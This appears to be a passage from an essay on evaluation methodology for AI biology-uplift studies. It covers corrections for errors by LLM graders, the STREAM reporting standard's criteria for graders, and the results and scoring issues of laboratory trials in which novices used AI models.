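Statisticians devised this correction in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders, estimating $s$ and $f$ from answers that people have also graded. The correction recovers the true rates in the worked example, since $(0.27-0.2)/0.7$ is 10% and $(0.41-0.2)/0.7$ is 30%. In simulations with 1,000 answers and 200 more graded by people, the usual confidence interval around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time, as it should.

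The method assumes that the grader's error rates are the same in the expert-graded sample as in the answers being corrected. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length and style can affect a grader's verdicts, and this matters in an uplift study. If experts check only baseline answers for the grader that passes 35% of bad AI-assisted answers, they find an $f$ of 0.2, and the correction changes the AI-assisted group's 51.5% to 45%. The estimated uplift is then 35 points, further from the true 20 than the uncorrected 24.5. To avoid this, experts need to grade a random sample from each group, and the researchers need to correct each group separately.

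A simpler correction, which doesn't require estimating $s$ and $f$, takes the model grader's pass rate for the whole group and adds the average difference between the expert's and the model's verdicts (expert minus model) in the subsample. If experts would pass 10 of every 100 answers and the model passes 27, the average difference is −17 points, and adding it to 27% gives 10%. Lee and colleagues show that this estimate becomes biased when the expert-graded answers come from a set with a different true pass rate. Drawing the subsample at random from the trial's own answers avoids that problem, and making the correction separately for each group also removes differential grading error. The same method works for scores as well as pass/fail verdicts.

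Both corrections make the uplift estimate less precise. The table is for a trial with 100 answers per group, true pass rates of 10% and 30%, and the original grader, with $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.2$. The expert subsample is 30 random answers from each group.

| Who grades | Average estimate (points) | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Experts grade all 200 answers | 20 | ±11 |
| Model grades all 200, with no correction | 14 | ±13 |
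| Experts grade 60, and nobody uses the model | 20 | ±20 |
| Model grades all 200, corrected for $s$ and $f$ | 20 | ±25 |
| Model grades all 200, corrected by the average difference | 20 | ±20 |
| The same, with a model that is right 95% of the time | 20 | ±14 |

With the original grader, the researchers could estimate uplift just as well from the 60 expert grades alone. Estimating $s$ and $f$ separately would be worse, partly because 30 baseline answers would include only about three good ones. Combined with the more accurate grader, 60 expert grades are about as informative as 113 would be alone.

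The average-difference method improves on expert grades alone only if the difference between the expert's and the model's verdicts varies less from answer to answer than the expert's verdict does. When nearly every answer is bad, the expert's verdicts barely vary, so the model has to be very accurate to add anything. Lee and colleagues derive a similar condition for the correction with $s$ and $f$. If a grader is equally accurate on good and bad answers and can grade an unlimited number of them, it has to be right about 93% of the time to help when the true pass rate is 10%, and about 87% when the pass rate is 30%.

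Lee and colleagues also tested seven model graders on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers to the same question. None was accurate enough to beat using the human votes alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another general benchmark, even the much weaker GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough. A grader's accuracy on the particular task therefore matters more than its general capability. Neither benchmark involves anything like a weapons-related protocol.

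Lee and colleagues also treat the human verdict as true, so if the experts miss a critical error, the correction reproduces their mistake.

### What the STREAM standard asks for

A reader can apply these corrections only if a study reports enough about its graders. STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria. A study earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting the criterion completely. Six criteria deal directly with graders of written answers.

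| Topic | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Who the human graders were | Qualifications and employer | Number, recruitment and any training |
| How they graded | Instructions or rubric, and whether grading was blind | Graders per answer, and how they settled disagreements |
| How far they agreed | A general statement | A statistic such as kappa, or a reason for not giving one |
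| Which model graded | The base model | Any changes to it |
| How it graded | Rubric, instructions and basis for its judgments | A sample prompt, and how it combined repeated scores |
| Whether anyone checked the model | Against people, another model grader or nothing, with the number and qualifications of any people | An agreement statistic, and whether the check covered all the answers |

A separate criterion covers who wrote the answer key or rubric and how they checked it. Developers can withhold sensitive material if they show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body vouches for it in the report.

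These requirements would fill many of the gaps in OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards, but a study could meet them all and still not give readers enough information to correct its uplift estimate. In the example answer for the last criterion, three microbiologists grade a large random sample, 10% of 1,920 responses, and their scores have a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the model grader's. But readers can't calculate $s$ or $f$ from a rank correlation, and the criterion doesn't require separate figures for different groups of answers. For a pass/fail test, eight numbers would be enough: how many answers both graders passed, both failed, only the expert passed and only the model passed, in each of the two groups.

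The standard also allows full credit for a developer that never checked its model grader, as long as it briefly explains why. This is consistent with the standard's purpose, which is to judge how well developers report their tests and not how good the tests are, but it means that a high score doesn't show the grading was reliable.

McCaslin and colleagues wrote this version for benchmarks and warn that it isn't enough for uplift studies with human participants. Their preliminary advice for those studies focuses on the task, the participants, the control group and training in how to use AI.

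In one of their benchmark examples, three graders discuss each disputed answer and drop the question if they can't reach consensus, which removes 7% of the responses. Handling disputed plans this way could bias an uplift study. If experts found fluent but faulty plans the hardest to agree on, the study would drop more of them from the AI-assisted group and overstate that group's success.

### When the laboratory does the grading

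The largest laboratory trial so far used instruments to measure what participants produced, and had no written answers to grade. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet and 77 to use both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Staff mixed the two groups' samples before assessment, so the assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

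Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant. The trial was designed for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, and with so few successes it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result doesn't rule out a useful benefit from the models, which are now more than a year old.

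The participants with models did make more progress, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-culture task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group (P = 0.059). As with the choice between averaging points and failing a whole plan, the result depends on the scoring rule. A rubric with one point per step would have favoured the group with models, while an all-or-nothing rule showed no advantage. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.7 to 2.6.

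Success rates this low would be very hard to measure with a text grader. If the grader from the worked example had assessed written plans with true pass rates of 5.2% and 6.6%, the measured rates would have been about 24% and 25%. If it had passed 35% of the bad AI-assisted plans, the measured uplift would have been 13 percentage points.

Expert graders would have faced a related difficulty, because they too would have been reading text. In the UK AI Security Institute's trial, models greatly raised non-experts' odds of writing a feasible virology protocol. The laboratory trial had different tasks and participants, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a large gain in writing protocols may not bring a similar gain in carrying them out. Hong and colleagues found that participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner but requested the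 correct materials at about the same rate as the internet group. Models often gave them incorrect genetic sequences and reagents. A grader who gave points for a complete list of materials could have counted those requests as progress.

Measuring results with instruments still requires some judgment. Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial had ended, because the materials they supplied made the original mark too hard to reach. They did this before learning which participants had used models, so they couldn't have chosen the new mark to favour either group.

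The smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, also used a physical test. Ten employees tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, and a mass spectrometer checked for it. Three of the five with an OpenAI model succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. The paper reports that one more person in the internet group succeeded on a second attempt, which should apparently bring the group's total to two of five, but it gives the total as three. In a group of five, a difference of one person changes the success rate by 20 percentage points, more than most of the grading errors in the worked examples do.

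Participants in the pilot also complained that the model's answers were often too detailed and that reading them slowed the work down. A grader looking for completeness would probably have rewarded the same detail.

A novice can fail in the laboratory with a sound protocol, so laboratory trials can't replace a check of the graders. To test the graders, experienced technicians would have to carry out a random sample of written plans for harmless tasks, without knowing how the experts or the model had scored them. The sample would have to include plans that the experts and the model rejected. Comparing the grades with the results would give separate values of $s$ and $f$ for the experts and for the model.
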